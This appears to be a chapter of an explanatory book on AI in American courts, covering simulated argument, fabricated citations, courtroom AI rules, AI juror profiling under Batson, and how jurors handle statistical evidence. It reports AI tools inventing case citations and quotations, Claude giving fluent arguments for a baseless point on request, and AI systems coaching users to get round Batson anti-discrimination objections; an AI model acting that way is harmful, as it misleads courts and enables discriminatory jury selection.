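The comparison was not blind, and Unikowsky was judging Claude's performance against his own. The justices had put their questions to him, so they could not press Claude when an answer was evasive. He left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers, because its argument had diverged from his. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, point out that the audio needed substantial editing. Claude also worked from finished briefs, and Unikowsky reports a consensus among lawyers that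 briefs affect the outcome of an appeal more than oral argument does. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a 2025 model could answer hard questions about a case that others had prepared.

One of Unikowsky's tests is more worrying than he intended. He asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment supported his side of *Williams*. The amendment ended Prohibition and has nothing to do with the case. Claude at first resisted, but when he insisted it produced three neat analogies. One was that the amendment, like the Supremacy Clause, shows how constitutional text draws clear lines between state and federal power. Unikowsky considers this answer clearly better than anything a human lawyer could have produced on the spot, and he is probably right. But a human lawyer who floundered would have given the justice a sign that the point was hopeless, and a fluent answer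 removes that sign.

Judges can recognise good legal analysis by AI when they know the subject. Bloomberg Law's *Kagan Says She Was Impressed by AI Bot Claude's Legal Analysis* reports that Justice Elena Kagan praised Claude's analysis of the Supreme Court's divided opinions on the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Kagan had written both majority and dissenting opinions on that clause. A trial judge reading about epidemiology for the first time would have far less knowledge with which to evaluate an AI's analysis.

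### AI in the preparation of cases

Lawyers have mostly used AI before they reach the courtroom. *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues) describes a TED talk by Neal Katyal, who argued against President Trump's tariffs in the Supreme Court in 2025. Katyal said he had practised with Harvey, a legal AI system, after training it on every question a justice had asked in 25 years, and that it predicted "the contours of the very argument I would face". The law professor Josh Blackman has objected that many of Harvey's predictions matched the justices' actual questions only in topic.

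In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), Zhang's group, most of them at Princeton, tested how well AI models can simulate Supreme Court justices. The models read transcripts from 62 cases the Court heard in 2024 and predicted what a particular justice would say next. Human annotators then compared pairs of possible questions and chose the more realistic one. The best simulator had a win rate of 55.6 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for the justices' real remarks. This doesn't show that the models were better at being justices, because they were instructed to probe the argument every time, while a real justice sometimes talks about procedure, and annotators may prefer the more interesting remark. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60 percent of the legal issues raised in the real arguments, but even the best fully addressed only 41 percent.

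The simulators were much worse at noticing problems. In one test, the advocate switched to arguing for the other side, and the simulated justices objected less than 10 percent of the time. The best models caught more than 80 percent of the errors in seven of ten kinds of faulty reasoning, but all the models had trouble with errors involving numbers and sampling, the kinds that Ruth's and Halden's experts accuse each other of making. The study's models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not the newest by 2026, so later ones may do better. An advocate who rehearsed only against simulators like these would have fluent answers to likely questions but little practice defending a weak statistic.

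Trial lawyers can also rehearse on simulated jurors. Testing arguments this way used to be limited to clients who could afford mock trials, and a trial team might run one or two. In *Designing Persuasion*, Yoon (2026), a partner at a large Californian law firm, describes showing three versions of an opening statement to dozens of AI-generated jurors overnight. One group found the technology too complex and another responded to a story about trust, and he rewrote the statement by morning. He gives no data on whether real jurors react as the simulated ones do. If they do, a lawyer could use simulations to find the most persuasive version of a case without making its arguments any sounder.

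Others expect AI to speed up the work on exhibits. Murray (2026), in *Real-Time AI Advocacy*, imagines a lawyer who uploads the opposing expert's report, asks the AI to find inconsistencies between the stated method and the results, confirms one of them, and then asks for a bar chart that shows the difference in red. A graphic designer might have needed several drafts for the same chart. This use of AI would help a jury, because the lawyer has verified the flaw and the chart makes it easy to see, but the same tools would produce an equally clear chart of a discrepancy that doesn't matter.

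There is less evidence from real trials. Bolado (2026), in *AI Played Key Role In Miami Boat Crash Acquittal, Atty Says*, reports that a defence lawyer told a panel in Miami in November 2026 that AI had played a key role, from jury selection to closing statements, in winning an acquittal over a fatal boat crash. The details match the trial of the property developer George Pino, whom a jury of six found not guilty of manslaughter and vessel homicide. According to CBS News' *George Pino found not guilty in 2022 boat crash that killed teen*, the lead defence lawyer credited the testimony in a statement after the verdict, including that of eyewitnesses who had seen no signs that Pino was impaired. The later claim about AI's role is hard to test because nobody can rerun the trial without the AI.

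A California litigant without a lawyer overturned a $55,000 judgment on appeal using only AI tools, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?*. The same problem arises here, because the tools may have out-argued the other side or may have helped someone with a good case present it properly for the first time.

Lawyers for poor defendants might gain the most from AI, but they have been slow to use it. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people working in American public defence, and 10 of the 17 had not used it professionally. Interviewees mentioned cost, office rules, the risk of exposing clients' secrets, and poor results. They saw the most promise in sorting through evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and the least in courtroom work and defence strategy, which they thought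 depended on judgment and human relationships.

### Invented citations

The best-documented effect of AI on legal argument so far is the citation of nonexistent cases in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined lawyers $5,000 for such citations. Ehrlich (2025), in *AI in the courts*, calls this the first sanction of its kind and had expected it to scare other lawyers into checking their work, but it did not. Cheong and colleagues report in an updated version of their paper that, by April 2026, one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated citations. People representing themselves were responsible for 803 of them, lawyers for 509 and judges for 16.

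A Pennsylvania case shows how a judge can expose errors in a lawyer's brief. In December 2025, Judge Matthew Wolf interrupted an experienced lawyer at the start of his argument and went through the errors in his brief one by one, including quotations that did not exist. He asked who had written the brief and whether it contained AI hallucinations, and the lawyer apologised, according to WPSU's *Judges are identifying suspected AI hallucinations in Pa. court cases* (2026). Lawyers who submit false citations can lose the judge's trust, be fined and, in the worst cases, lose their licence to practise, whereas persuaders in the experiments faced almost no penalty for false claims.

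A nonexistent case is the easiest false claim to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look it up. Invented quotations from real cases take longer to find, because someone has to read the case. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court reprimanded a lawyer for such quotations in *United States v. Johnson-Ferris* and appointed new counsel for the defendant. When a brief quotes a real case accurately but draws a subtly wrong conclusion from it, only a reader who understands the law will notice. The tracker counts only errors that courts have noticed, so it can't show how many of the harder-to-spot errors they miss.

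Judges sometimes miss even errors that are easy to check. In March 2026, a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations that the parties had submitted. In Mississippi, a federal judge's own order in a dispute over school teaching cited a nonexistent appellate decision and quoted invented legislation, after a law clerk used an AI tool to help draft it. The judge called the errors clerical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts that the federal appeals court disagreed in October 2026 and sent the case to another judge. Both judges had the authority and training to find the mistakes in minutes, but they didn't look. It's hard to be confident that busy courts will be more careful with nine hundred technical criticisms.

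### Who may address a court

American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI use, by Cheong and colleagues' count, and the orders differ widely. Judge Christopher Boyko, who sits in a federal court in Ohio, bars lawyers and self-represented parties from using AI to prepare any filing, except for ordinary legal and internet search engines. Judge Nina Wang, in Colorado, allows it but requires every filing to include a signed statement about whether anyone used generative AI, and a certificate that a human has checked the language and the citations. In April 2026 she rejected a litigant's argument that this requirement violated his freedom of speech. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy agreed with her in *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), since courts already compel lawyers to include many other statements in their briefs. One lawyer whom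 Cheong's group interviewed considered disclosure orders unenforceable because nobody agrees on what counts as generative AI.

Spoken argument is different because the court can see who is talking. In January 2023, the company DoNotPay offered a million dollars to any lawyer who would argue in the Supreme Court by repeating whatever its AI said through an earpiece. In March 2025, a man representing himself before a New York appeals court tried to present his case through an AI avatar, and the judges were displeased. A few months later, Unikowsky wrote that he could find no specific ethics rule against using AI during a hearing, and he thought few courts had banned it. He was also certain that unprepared lawyers were already reading out AI answers in video hearings, where the judge can't see their screens.

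In November 2026, a lawyer in Illinois used AI to answer a judge's questions in court. He represented a man who was suing United States Steel, and he consulted his phone before answering nearly every question from Judge Nancy Rosenstengel. He continued after she told him to argue the case himself. The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom* quotes her complaint that he never seemed to pause to consider whether an answer was accurate or served his client. She did not sanction him, and she found no fabricated citations in his written filings, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge*. But on 30 November she barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI to present an argument or during a trial in her courtroom, writing that AI agents are not licensed attorneys in her district or any other.

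The lawyer defended himself by saying that AI could help employees take on companies with far greater resources. Unikowsky had made a similar argument when proposing a court pilot in which only people without lawyers could use AI to argue. The AI would be instructed to cite nothing outside the briefs. Rosenstengel's order also applies to people without lawyers.

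## Choosing jurors with surveys and AI profiles

An order like Rosenstengel's does not stop lawyers from using AI outside the courtroom to study potential jurors. Lawyers in American jury trials help choose the jurors, and for more than fifty years some have tried to do this scientifically. If AI has made them much better at it, an advocate could gain an advantage before discussing any evidence.

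### Questions, challenges and strikes

For Ruth Dale's lawsuit against Halden Chemical, the court would summon more people than the jury needs. The judge, the lawyers or both would then question this panel, a stage called voir dire, sometimes after the panel has filled in questionnaires. They might ask whether anyone owns Halden shares or has lost a relative to cancer. Lawyers cannot pick jurors, but they can object to individuals in two ways. *The Evolving Debate Over Batson's Procedures for Peremptory Challenges* (2020), from the National Association of Attorneys General, covers both. A challenge for cause asks the judge to remove someone who cannot be impartial, such as the shareholder. A peremptory challenge, or strike, removes someone without any stated reason, and a federal civil trial normally allows each side three.

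The Supreme Court has limited the reasons for which lawyers may strike jurors. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a case in which a prosecutor had struck a series of Black jurors, it held that strikes based on race violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) extended the rule to sex, after the state's lawyer had struck a series of men in a paternity and child support case. When the other side objects and can point to signs of discrimination, the lawyer has to give a neutral reason, though not necessarily a good one, and the judge decides whether it is the real reason.

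Lawyers can still strike people for what they know. If Halden's defence depended on a misleading statistical argument, its lawyer could strike the one panel member who teaches statistics. Ruth's lawyer could do the same if her case depended on weak statistics.

Voir dire also fails to catch some biased jurors. Ferguson (2025), in *Generating Bias*, recounts the trial of Miguel Angel Peña-Rodriguez, whom a jury convicted of unlawful sexual contact and harassment. Two jurors then told his lawyer that another juror, a former law enforcement officer, had argued he was guilty because Mexican men had a certain "bravado". A better search of that juror's past might have kept him off the jury, which is the best argument for looking beyond what prospective jurors say in court.

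### From hunches to surveys

Trial lawyers traditionally relied on stereotypes to choose jurors. Clarence Darrow thought wealthy jurors tended to convict, and Melvin Belli thought married people were more forgiving, according to *Scientific Jury Selection* (Giewat, 2008), a trial consultant's review of a book by the psychologists Joel Lieberman and Bruce Sales. Some of the stereotypes were racial. In 1986, the year of *Batson*, a Philadelphia prosecutor made a training video that advised against seating Black women in capital cases.

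Lieberman and Sales trace scientific jury selection to the Harrisburg Seven trial of 1972, in which the government accused seven opponents of the Vietnam War of plotting to kidnap Henry Kissinger. Sociologists and psychologists who sympathised with the defendants surveyed the community and drew up a profile of the jurors the defence should want. The jury deadlocked on the conspiracy charge. Paid consultants later used the method in complex civil cases and celebrity trials, including those of O.J. Simpson and Martha Stewart.

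Consultants usually start by telephoning people in the area where the trial will take place and asking about their backgrounds, attitudes and views of the case. They then calculate which traits correlate with each view. Finally, they rate each prospective juror on those traits, often using a questionnaire.

The success of scientific jury selection is hard to measure because nobody can try the same case again with a different jury. Before the McMartin preschool trial in Los Angeles, a 1986 survey found that about 90 percent of county residents believed two of the defendants were guilty of child molestation. The defence used scientific jury selection and neither defendant was convicted, but that could be because of the selection, the evidence or both.

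### How much a profile can predict

Most studies have instead measured how closely jurors' traits correlate with their verdicts. In a study published in 1980, 367 actual jurors listened to recordings of four short simulated trials, for murder, rape, robbery and an accident claim. Their backgrounds and attitudes together accounted for 5 to 16 percent of the variation in the verdicts they preferred. Giewat gives a range of 1 to 10 percent for what juror characteristics can add, and reports Lieberman and Sales's conclusion that the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better.

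A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and squaring it gives the share of variation explained. A profile that explains 10 percent therefore has a correlation of √0.10, or about 0.32. Suppose that 20 people on a panel of 40 lean towards Ruth and 20 towards Halden, and that the profile labels 20 each way. With a correlation of *r*, it labels a share of (1 + *r*)/2 correctly:

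| Variation explained | Correlation | Panel members labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 55% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 66% |
| 16% | 0.40 | 70% |

At 10 percent, about 13 of the 20 people labelled as favouring Ruth do lean towards her, and about 7 lean towards Halden. If Halden's lawyer uses all three strikes on people with that label, she removes about two real opponents on average, compared with one and a half if she strikes at random. She could do somewhat better by striking only the most extreme scores, but an experienced lawyer without a profile doesn't strike at random either. The advantage would matter most when the evidence is closely balanced, and the remaining jurors still have to deliberate.

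Evidence from real trials supports this. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition* uses data on noncapital felony trials in four large state courts. Juries with higher average incomes and more religious members acquitted on fewer counts, and juries with more Black members convicted on fewer counts. The strength of the evidence had a larger effect than these characteristics did.

No juror profile seems to work from one case to the next. *Scientific Jury Selection* (Diamond, 1990) found that researchers had not been able to describe a typical defence, plaintiff or prosecution juror, and that the method's modest successes included making lawyers and their clients feel more confident. A later review, *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, concluded that flaws in the studies prevented a clear judgment of the method's value.

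Attitudes predict jurors' decisions better than demographic traits do, and specific attitudes predict them better than general ones. Giewat says a lawyer learns more by asking jurors how often they think corporations cheat to get ahead than by asking whether they dislike large corporations. He also remembers an employment discrimination case in which devout Baptists turned against a plaintiff with a strong claim because he had been unfaithful to his wife. No general profile of plaintiff-friendly jurors would have included that. AI might find such specific attitudes in what people have written online, so the old figures do not set a firm limit on what it could achieve.

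### Profiles from notes and online traces

AI has clearly made it faster to gather information about jurors. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) recounts a brain injury trial in May 2026, as described by Nick Kosiavelon, who defends insurance cases in Massachusetts. Within an hour of seeing the list of potential jurors, he said, his opponents from the Florida-based firm Morgan & Morgan had each person's social media posts, property records, education and employment on their laptops, and they quickly decided whom to exclude. He did not know what software they used, and the firm could not be reached for comment. Insurers blame such methods for rising awards, but they have an obvious interest in saying so.

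Other tools turn the information into scores. Around 2020, Vijilent and Voltaire used IBM software to rate jurors on five personality traits from their public posts, and left lawyers to judge what the ratings meant for the case. Momus Analytics went further and ranked the panel from best juror to worst. According to Vice's *This Company Is Using Racially-Biased Algorithms to Select Jurors*, the company's patent application treated a master's degree, a job with the postal service and support for hunting as signs that a juror was a leader, and work as a boat captain as a sign that a juror was not. Leslie Ellis, then president of the American Society of Trial Consultants, said she would not rely on such traits.

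Vijilent's founder, Rosanna Garcia, had considered predicting verdicts too, but estimated that she would need the outcomes of more than a hundred juries to train a model, and such data are hard to get. Momus credited its methodology with more than $940 million in verdicts since 2008. A list of wins doesn't show how often the same lawyers would have won without the methodology.

Some lawyers now use chatbots to help choose jurors. In 2026 a Florida jury acquitted Tracey Adams, a fire battalion chief in Palm Beach County, of stalking a neighbour. Prosecutors said she had cursed at the neighbour and played AC/DC's "Highway to Hell" after her cats went missing. Her lawyers, Bobby Gonzalez and Valentin Rodriguez, say they entered their notes on each potential juror into ChatGPT and Claude, including jobs, attitudes, pet ownership and views on free speech. The software returned profiles, suggested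 follow-up questions and predicted who would become foreperson. Gonzalez says it also updated its estimate of the chance of winning as the jury's make-up changed, ending at 57 percent. He told a reporter that he considers it malpractice not to use AI for a client, according to EIN Presswire's *AI Use in Florida Jury Selection Sparks Debate Over Fairness* (2026).

The acquittal does little to support these claims. A conviction would have been almost as consistent with an estimate of 57 percent, and it would take roughly 400 trials to distinguish such a forecast from a coin toss. The jury decided in about 30 minutes, so the free speech defence may have been strong enough to persuade most juries. The software may well have helped the lawyers ask better questions, but that is a smaller benefit than predicting a verdict.

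### Arguments tested on simulated jurors

Lawyers can also use AI to rehearse a case on simulated jurors, as Yoon did with his opening statement. InfoTrack, a company that sells legal software, names Viewpoints.ai and Jury Simulator as platforms whose simulated jurors read the evidence. Rabb reports that some injury firms instead hire online mock juries of up to 1,200 real people. Simulated juries are cheaper, but lawyers need to know whether they react as people do.

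Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 language models as jurors on 500 disputed criminal cases. GPT-5.4, one of the 20, wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each case had two versions of the defendant, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it. Each model played 12 jurors with political views ranging from conservative to liberal, and chose a verdict with and without a statement by the defendant. Wu scored the severity of each verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

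The defendant's statement left between 68 and 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. On average, five models became more lenient and fifteen became harsher, often because the simulated juror took remorse as an admission. The statement lowered Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts by 0.55 points and raised Qwen3's by 0.59, so a defence lawyer using these two models to decide whether her client should speak would get opposite advice.

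The best predictor of leniency was a match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background, which mattered more than how emotional or remorseful the statement was. Wu interprets this as consistent with research on human jurors, but a model instructed to play a conservative may be acting out a stereotype of conservatives. As a check, Wu had twelve people judge 25 of the cases. Like most of the models, they became slightly harsher after the statement, by 0.29 points, and 70 percent of their verdicts did not change. However, nearly all of them were political moderates, and they tended to overlook the defendant's background, so the study has no human evidence for the effect of this match, its strongest result. The simulated jurors also did not deliberate.

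In October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as the jury in a mock robbery trial at the University of North Carolina. They deliberated and unanimously acquitted a Black teenager, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). The judge in the real juvenile case behind the mock trial had found the defendant guilty. The National Law Review warns lawyers not to confuse reliability with validity, since a simulation can give the same answer every time without matching what a real jury would do. It recommends using AI to screen ideas before testing them on people.

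### Privacy and hidden discrimination

Jurors are ordinary people ordered to attend court, and few would expect a lawyer to read their old posts and property records. Alvarez, who sells a rival product, points out that lawyers who use chatbots are also passing information about jurors into systems the lawyers don't control. Defenders of the searches can cite the Peña-Rodriguez case, in which a juror's prejudice came to light only after the verdict.

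Discrimination in jury selection was common long before AI. One study of the post-*Batson* trials of 173 people on North Carolina's death row found that prosecutors had struck Black jurors at two and a half times the rate of others. *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives* (2025) calls the problem seemingly intractable. In 2005, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the use of racial and sexual stereotypes seemed "better organized and more systematized than ever before" (quoted in *Striking the Peremptory Strike*).

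AI could make such discrimination harder to detect. Momus's patent application used race openly, listing Asian and South American descent among the signs of a leader. In *Stacking the Deck*, Serra (2026) is more concerned with tools that leave out race but use postcodes, surnames and writing styles that correlate with it. Under *Batson*, the judge must decide whether the lawyer intended to discriminate, and a lawyer who follows a ranking may not have. When the judge asks for a reason, the lawyer can truthfully say that the software gave the person a low score. Serra also reports tests in which AI systems coached users on how to get round *Batson* objections.

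The American Bar Association, which writes model ethics rules for states to adopt, addressed this in Formal Opinion 517 in July 2025. A lawyer who makes an unlawfully discriminatory strike commits professional misconduct if they knew or reasonably should have known it was unlawful, even when a client, consultant or computer program recommended it. Lawyers who use a program to rank jurors should therefore exercise "due diligence to acquire a general understanding of the methodology", according to ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*.

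That duty is hard to meet with a commercial product whose maker keeps the method secret. It is harder with a general chatbot, because its explanation for ranking someone low may not be the real reason. A lawyer could learn more by changing only the surname or postcode in a juror's notes and checking whether the ranking changes. According to McGuireWoods's summary, the opinion also permits strikes that other law allows, including those based on age, marital status, disability or socioeconomic status. A tool that scored people on income alone could therefore comply and still remove more Black jurors than white ones.

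Serra does not want to ban these tools, because they could give public defenders analysis that only rich clients could once buy. She would have courts audit the tools and judge strikes by their pattern instead of their motive. Judges in Washington State already use a test that does not depend on intent. According to the training handout *Ethics and Batson*, they ask whether an objective observer could see race or ethnicity as a factor in the strike, and they presume that some reasons are invalid, such as distrust of the police or living in a high-crime neighbourhood. Software can help enforce such rules as well as evade them. Researchers have used it to compare the questions prosecutors asked Black and white panel members in capital cases, and found measurable differences.

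Arizona abolished peremptory challenges in 2022, as England had done in 1988. *Striking the Peremptory Strike* argues that nothing in the US Constitution independently guarantees them, so other states could follow. Lawyers could still search for evidence of bias, but to remove a juror they would have to show it to a judge, and a low score from a program would not be enough.

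## What jurors understand of scientific and statistical evidence

The jurors who remain after the strikes have to follow the evidence, which sometimes includes a dispute between scientists. Juries have already decided cases much like Ruth Dale's. People who used the weedkiller Roundup have sued its maker, Monsanto, claiming that it gave them non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of cancer. Both sides call experts, and some juries have found for the plaintiff and others for Monsanto. After one plaintiff, Edwin Hardeman, won his trial, the judge wrote that there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review of research on jurors and science, opens with these cases. It quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who pointed out in 1901 that courts call experts because jurors lack the experts' knowledge, and then ask those jurors to choose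 between experts who disagree.

### How mock jury studies work

In much of the research, volunteers serve as mock jurors in a simulated trial. Researchers randomly assign them to versions that differ in one respect, such as how an expert words a statistic. If the groups reach different conclusions, that difference is the likely cause.

*Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016) describes research using two invented crimes, a rape in which the attacker left a bitemark and an attempted murder in which he left fingerprints on a mug. First, 904 people recruited online read two-page summaries. The team then filmed the trials in a mock courtroom, with law teachers playing the lawyers and a forensic scientist as the main witness, and edited the footage into 32 versions of 35 to 40 minutes each. In Phoenix, 876 people watched one version in groups of six to eight and filled in questionnaires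 before and after deliberating. Most groups reached a verdict within 20 minutes.

Many studies reproduce much less of a real trial. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, reviewed earlier experiments on DNA evidence. Several had used only college students, all had relied on short written summaries, and most had left out deliberation. Using students probably makes jurors look more capable than they are, because education improves understanding of this kind of evidence. Short summaries could make jurors look either more or less capable. A real jury hears a difficult point several times, from the expert, in cross-examination and in closing argument, but it also has to remember that point through days of other testimony. Mock verdicts have no consequences for a defendant, so volunteers may not try as hard as jurors do. Even the best simulations last little more than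 an hour, so they can show how people cope with one difficult argument but provide almost no evidence of how they would cope with nine hundred.

### Research methods

Ruth's epidemiologist compares people who were exposed to the solvent with people who were not. To see why, a juror has to understand what a control group is for. In survey data that Hans cites, 60 percent of American adults could identify the value of a control group, and 50 percent could recognise a scientific hypothesis. On a randomly drawn jury of twelve, about five people would need someone to explain why the study included unexposed people.

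An explanation may not change jurors' minds. Schweitzer varied whether a bitemark or fingerprint expert's method had passed scientific testing, and this had almost no effect on how jurors rated the evidence, even after they deliberated. They gave far more weight to the expert's experience and certainty. When the expert admitted that the method sometimes produces errors, jurors became less confident in the bitemark evidence but slightly more confident in the fingerprint evidence. Schweitzer thinks they were relying on what they already believed about each technique.

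Other researchers have found jurors more perceptive. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* summarises this disagreement and reports a 2011 experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which participants could tell strong forensic evidence from weak when they saw it by itself but did less well when it was part of a case. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies, but it offers courts little reassurance, because lawyers always present evidence as part of a case.

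People also judge a study by whether they like its conclusion. In a 1979 experiment described by Hans, participants read about two studies of the death penalty, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and reading both left the two groups further apart. A later study found the same tendency in law students and state court judges. Scientific knowledge may not help, since in a study of climate change the more scientifically literate participants were also more biased. If a lawyer can learn from an AI profile which conclusion a juror would prefer, the lawyer can also predict which studies that juror is likely to examine closely and which she is likely to accept with little scrutiny.

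Jurors can also lack information that they would have understood. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, an analysis of expert reports and testimony in an Australian case, found that the experts tended to omit or gloss over facts that a court would need to weigh their opinions.

### Probabilities and the prosecutor's fallacy

When forensic scientists report a match, they often add a random match probability, the chance that a person picked at random would also match. Jurors and lawyers regularly misinterpret this number. *Did the Prosecutor get it right?* gives an example of the mistake, in which a criminal leaves blood of a type that 1 person in 1,000 has, and a suspect called Fred has that type. The prosecutor argues that because an innocent person would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fred is innocent, and so a 99.9 percent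 chance that he is guilty.

Suppose that the culprit must be one of 10,001 men, and that apart from the blood there is no reason to suspect any of them more than the others. The culprit is certain to match, and about 1 in 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent men will match too, so about 11 men match in all. If Fred is one of them, the chance that he is the culprit is about 1 in 11, or 9 percent. The prosecutor has mistaken the chance that an innocent man matches for the chance that a matching man is innocent. Kaye and colleagues compare this to reasoning that because 99 percent of Peruvians speak Spanish, 99 percent of Spanish speakers must be Peruvian.

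The right answer depends on the other evidence. If the laboratory has made no mistake, the rule is

odds of guilt after the match = odds of guilt before the match ÷ random match probability.

Fred's odds of guilt before the match were 1 to 10,000. The match multiplies them by 1,000, giving 1 to 10, which is the 9 percent above. But if witnesses had already made Fred as likely to be guilty as innocent, the match would raise his odds from 1 to 1 to 1,000 to 1, or 99.9 percent. The prosecutor's number is correct when the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced, but far too high when the police have nothing except the blood.

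Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named this error the prosecutor's fallacy after talking to an experienced prosecutor who insisted on it. They also named the opposite error, the defence attorney's fallacy, which treats a match as irrelevant because many other people would match too. Fred's lawyer might commit it by arguing that the match proves nothing because ten other men have the same blood. But the match reduces the possible culprits from 10,001 to about 11, which makes Fred roughly 900 times more likely to be guilty than before.

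Thompson and Schumann then tested how often people made each error. In their first experiment, 144 undergraduates read that a man in a ski mask had robbed a liquor store, and estimated the chance that a suspect was guilty. They then learned that the suspect's hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask, and estimated again. Half read that there was only a 2 percent chance of such a match if he were innocent. The others read that 2 percent of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

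| Expert's wording | Prosecutor's fallacy | Defence attorney's fallacy | Average estimate of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent chance of a match if innocent | 22% | 8% | 72% |
| 2 percent of people, about 20,000 in the city | 4% | 17% | 53% |

The difference in the defence attorney's fallacy could be due to chance, but the other differences probably aren't. Both wordings are accurate, so a rule against misleading the jury probably wouldn't stop a lawyer from choosing the one that suited her client. A lawyer who tests opening statements on simulated jurors could test the wording of statistics the same way.

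With both wordings, students on average gave the match too little weight. Applying the rule above to each student's own first estimate gives an average of 93 percent, but the students' final estimates averaged 63 percent. Most of the experiments that Kaye and colleagues reviewed found the same tendency, although critics of statistical evidence had feared that precise numbers would overwhelm juries.

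In the second experiment, 73 students read explicit arguments for both fallacies. A detective thought there was a 10 percent chance that a man had committed a murder, then learned that the man and the killer shared a blood type found in 1 person in 100. The correct new estimate is 92 percent. According to the prosecution's argument, the estimate should be 99 percent. According to the defence's argument, the match had very little relevance because about 2,000 people in the city had the same blood type. Only 16 of the 73 students recognised that both arguments were wrong. About 29 percent accepted the prosecution's argument and 68 percent accepted the defence's. On average, the students thought the detective's estimate should rise to only 28 percent.

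Nearly half of the students who had so far read only the prosecution's argument gave the blood evidence no weight. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students noticed something "fishy" and decided to ignore the evidence altogether. If jurors do the same, a bad argument for sound evidence can make them reject the evidence, even if the opposing lawyer does nothing.

### A forensic match in a realistic trial

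Kaye, Hans and their co-authors ran a more realistic experiment at a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware, in 2003. They recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty but were not needed that day. These people formed 60 juries of eight, watched a 70-minute film of a trial and deliberated until they reached a unanimous verdict or gave up. The researchers based the trial on a real bank robbery prosecution in Connecticut, in which the police had found two hairs in the robber's discarded sweatshirt. They weakened the other evidence so that the hairs mattered more.

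The hairs yielded only mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother and identifies people much less precisely than nuclear DNA. An FBI analyst testified that 1 in 5,072 white men would match, which left about six in the area. The defence's expert, a genetics professor, put the number of men at 57. Some people carry two slightly different versions of this DNA (heteroplasmy), so the FBI does not rule out a man whose sample differs at a single point. The professor argued that the FBI should therefore have counted these near matches too. The prosecutor replied in his closing argument that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because nobody had shown that the defendant had it. He was wrong because the question was how many other men the test would not have ruled out.

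In *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007), the jurors correctly answered an average of 5.6 out of eight factual questions about the biology before deliberating. Nearly nine in ten knew that nuclear DNA is better than mitochondrial DNA at proving identity, a point both experts and both lawyers had made. As a false lead, the researchers also included a half-brother who shared only the defendant's father. Nobody in the trial explained that this ruled him out as a source of the hairs, but after deliberation 90 percent of jurors had worked it out. About two-thirds correctly answered that heteroplasmy still mattered even though the defendant didn't have it.

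The jurors had more trouble with the statistics. Forty percent agreed with the defence lawyer that the DNA evidence was completely worthless because other people could have left the hairs. No lawyer had argued for the prosecutor's fallacy, and Kaye and colleagues had to estimate indirectly how many jurors committed it. Among jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99 percent of people, 55 percent also said there was about a 1 percent chance that somebody else was the robber. But 39 percent of the jurors who had not accepted the 99 percent figure said the same, and they must have reached 1 percent some other way. Subtracting 39 from 55 gives an estimate of 16 percent for the fallacy. The researchers admit that this calculation is rough, and estimates from earlier studies range from 0.3 to 22 percent, partly because the studies worded the evidence differently.

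Jurors with more education and more courses in science and mathematics understood the DNA evidence better, and those with more reservations about science understood it less well. Jurors who understood it better also thought the defendant more likely to be guilty. Those who wrote at least two correct statements about mitochondrial DNA put the chance of guilt at 74 percent on average, compared with 55 percent for those who wrote none. It isn't clear whether understanding the evidence persuaded them or whether better-educated people tend to believe prosecution witnesses. Either way, a defence lawyer in such a trial would have a reason to strike the people best able to follow the evidence. In Hardeman's trial, the questionnaire for prospective jurors asked whether they or anyone close to them had training in epidemiology, statistics or toxicology.

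### Evidence as a story

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie offered an explanation of why jurors find statistics so hard to use. According to their story model, jurors build an account of what happened as they listen, rather than adding up the evidence for each side. They fill out this account with their knowledge of the world and their expectations of how stories go. They readily accept evidence that fits the account and may disregard evidence that doesn't. Hans concludes that jurors may not give scientific evidence enough weight, because they struggle to see what it implies for their story.

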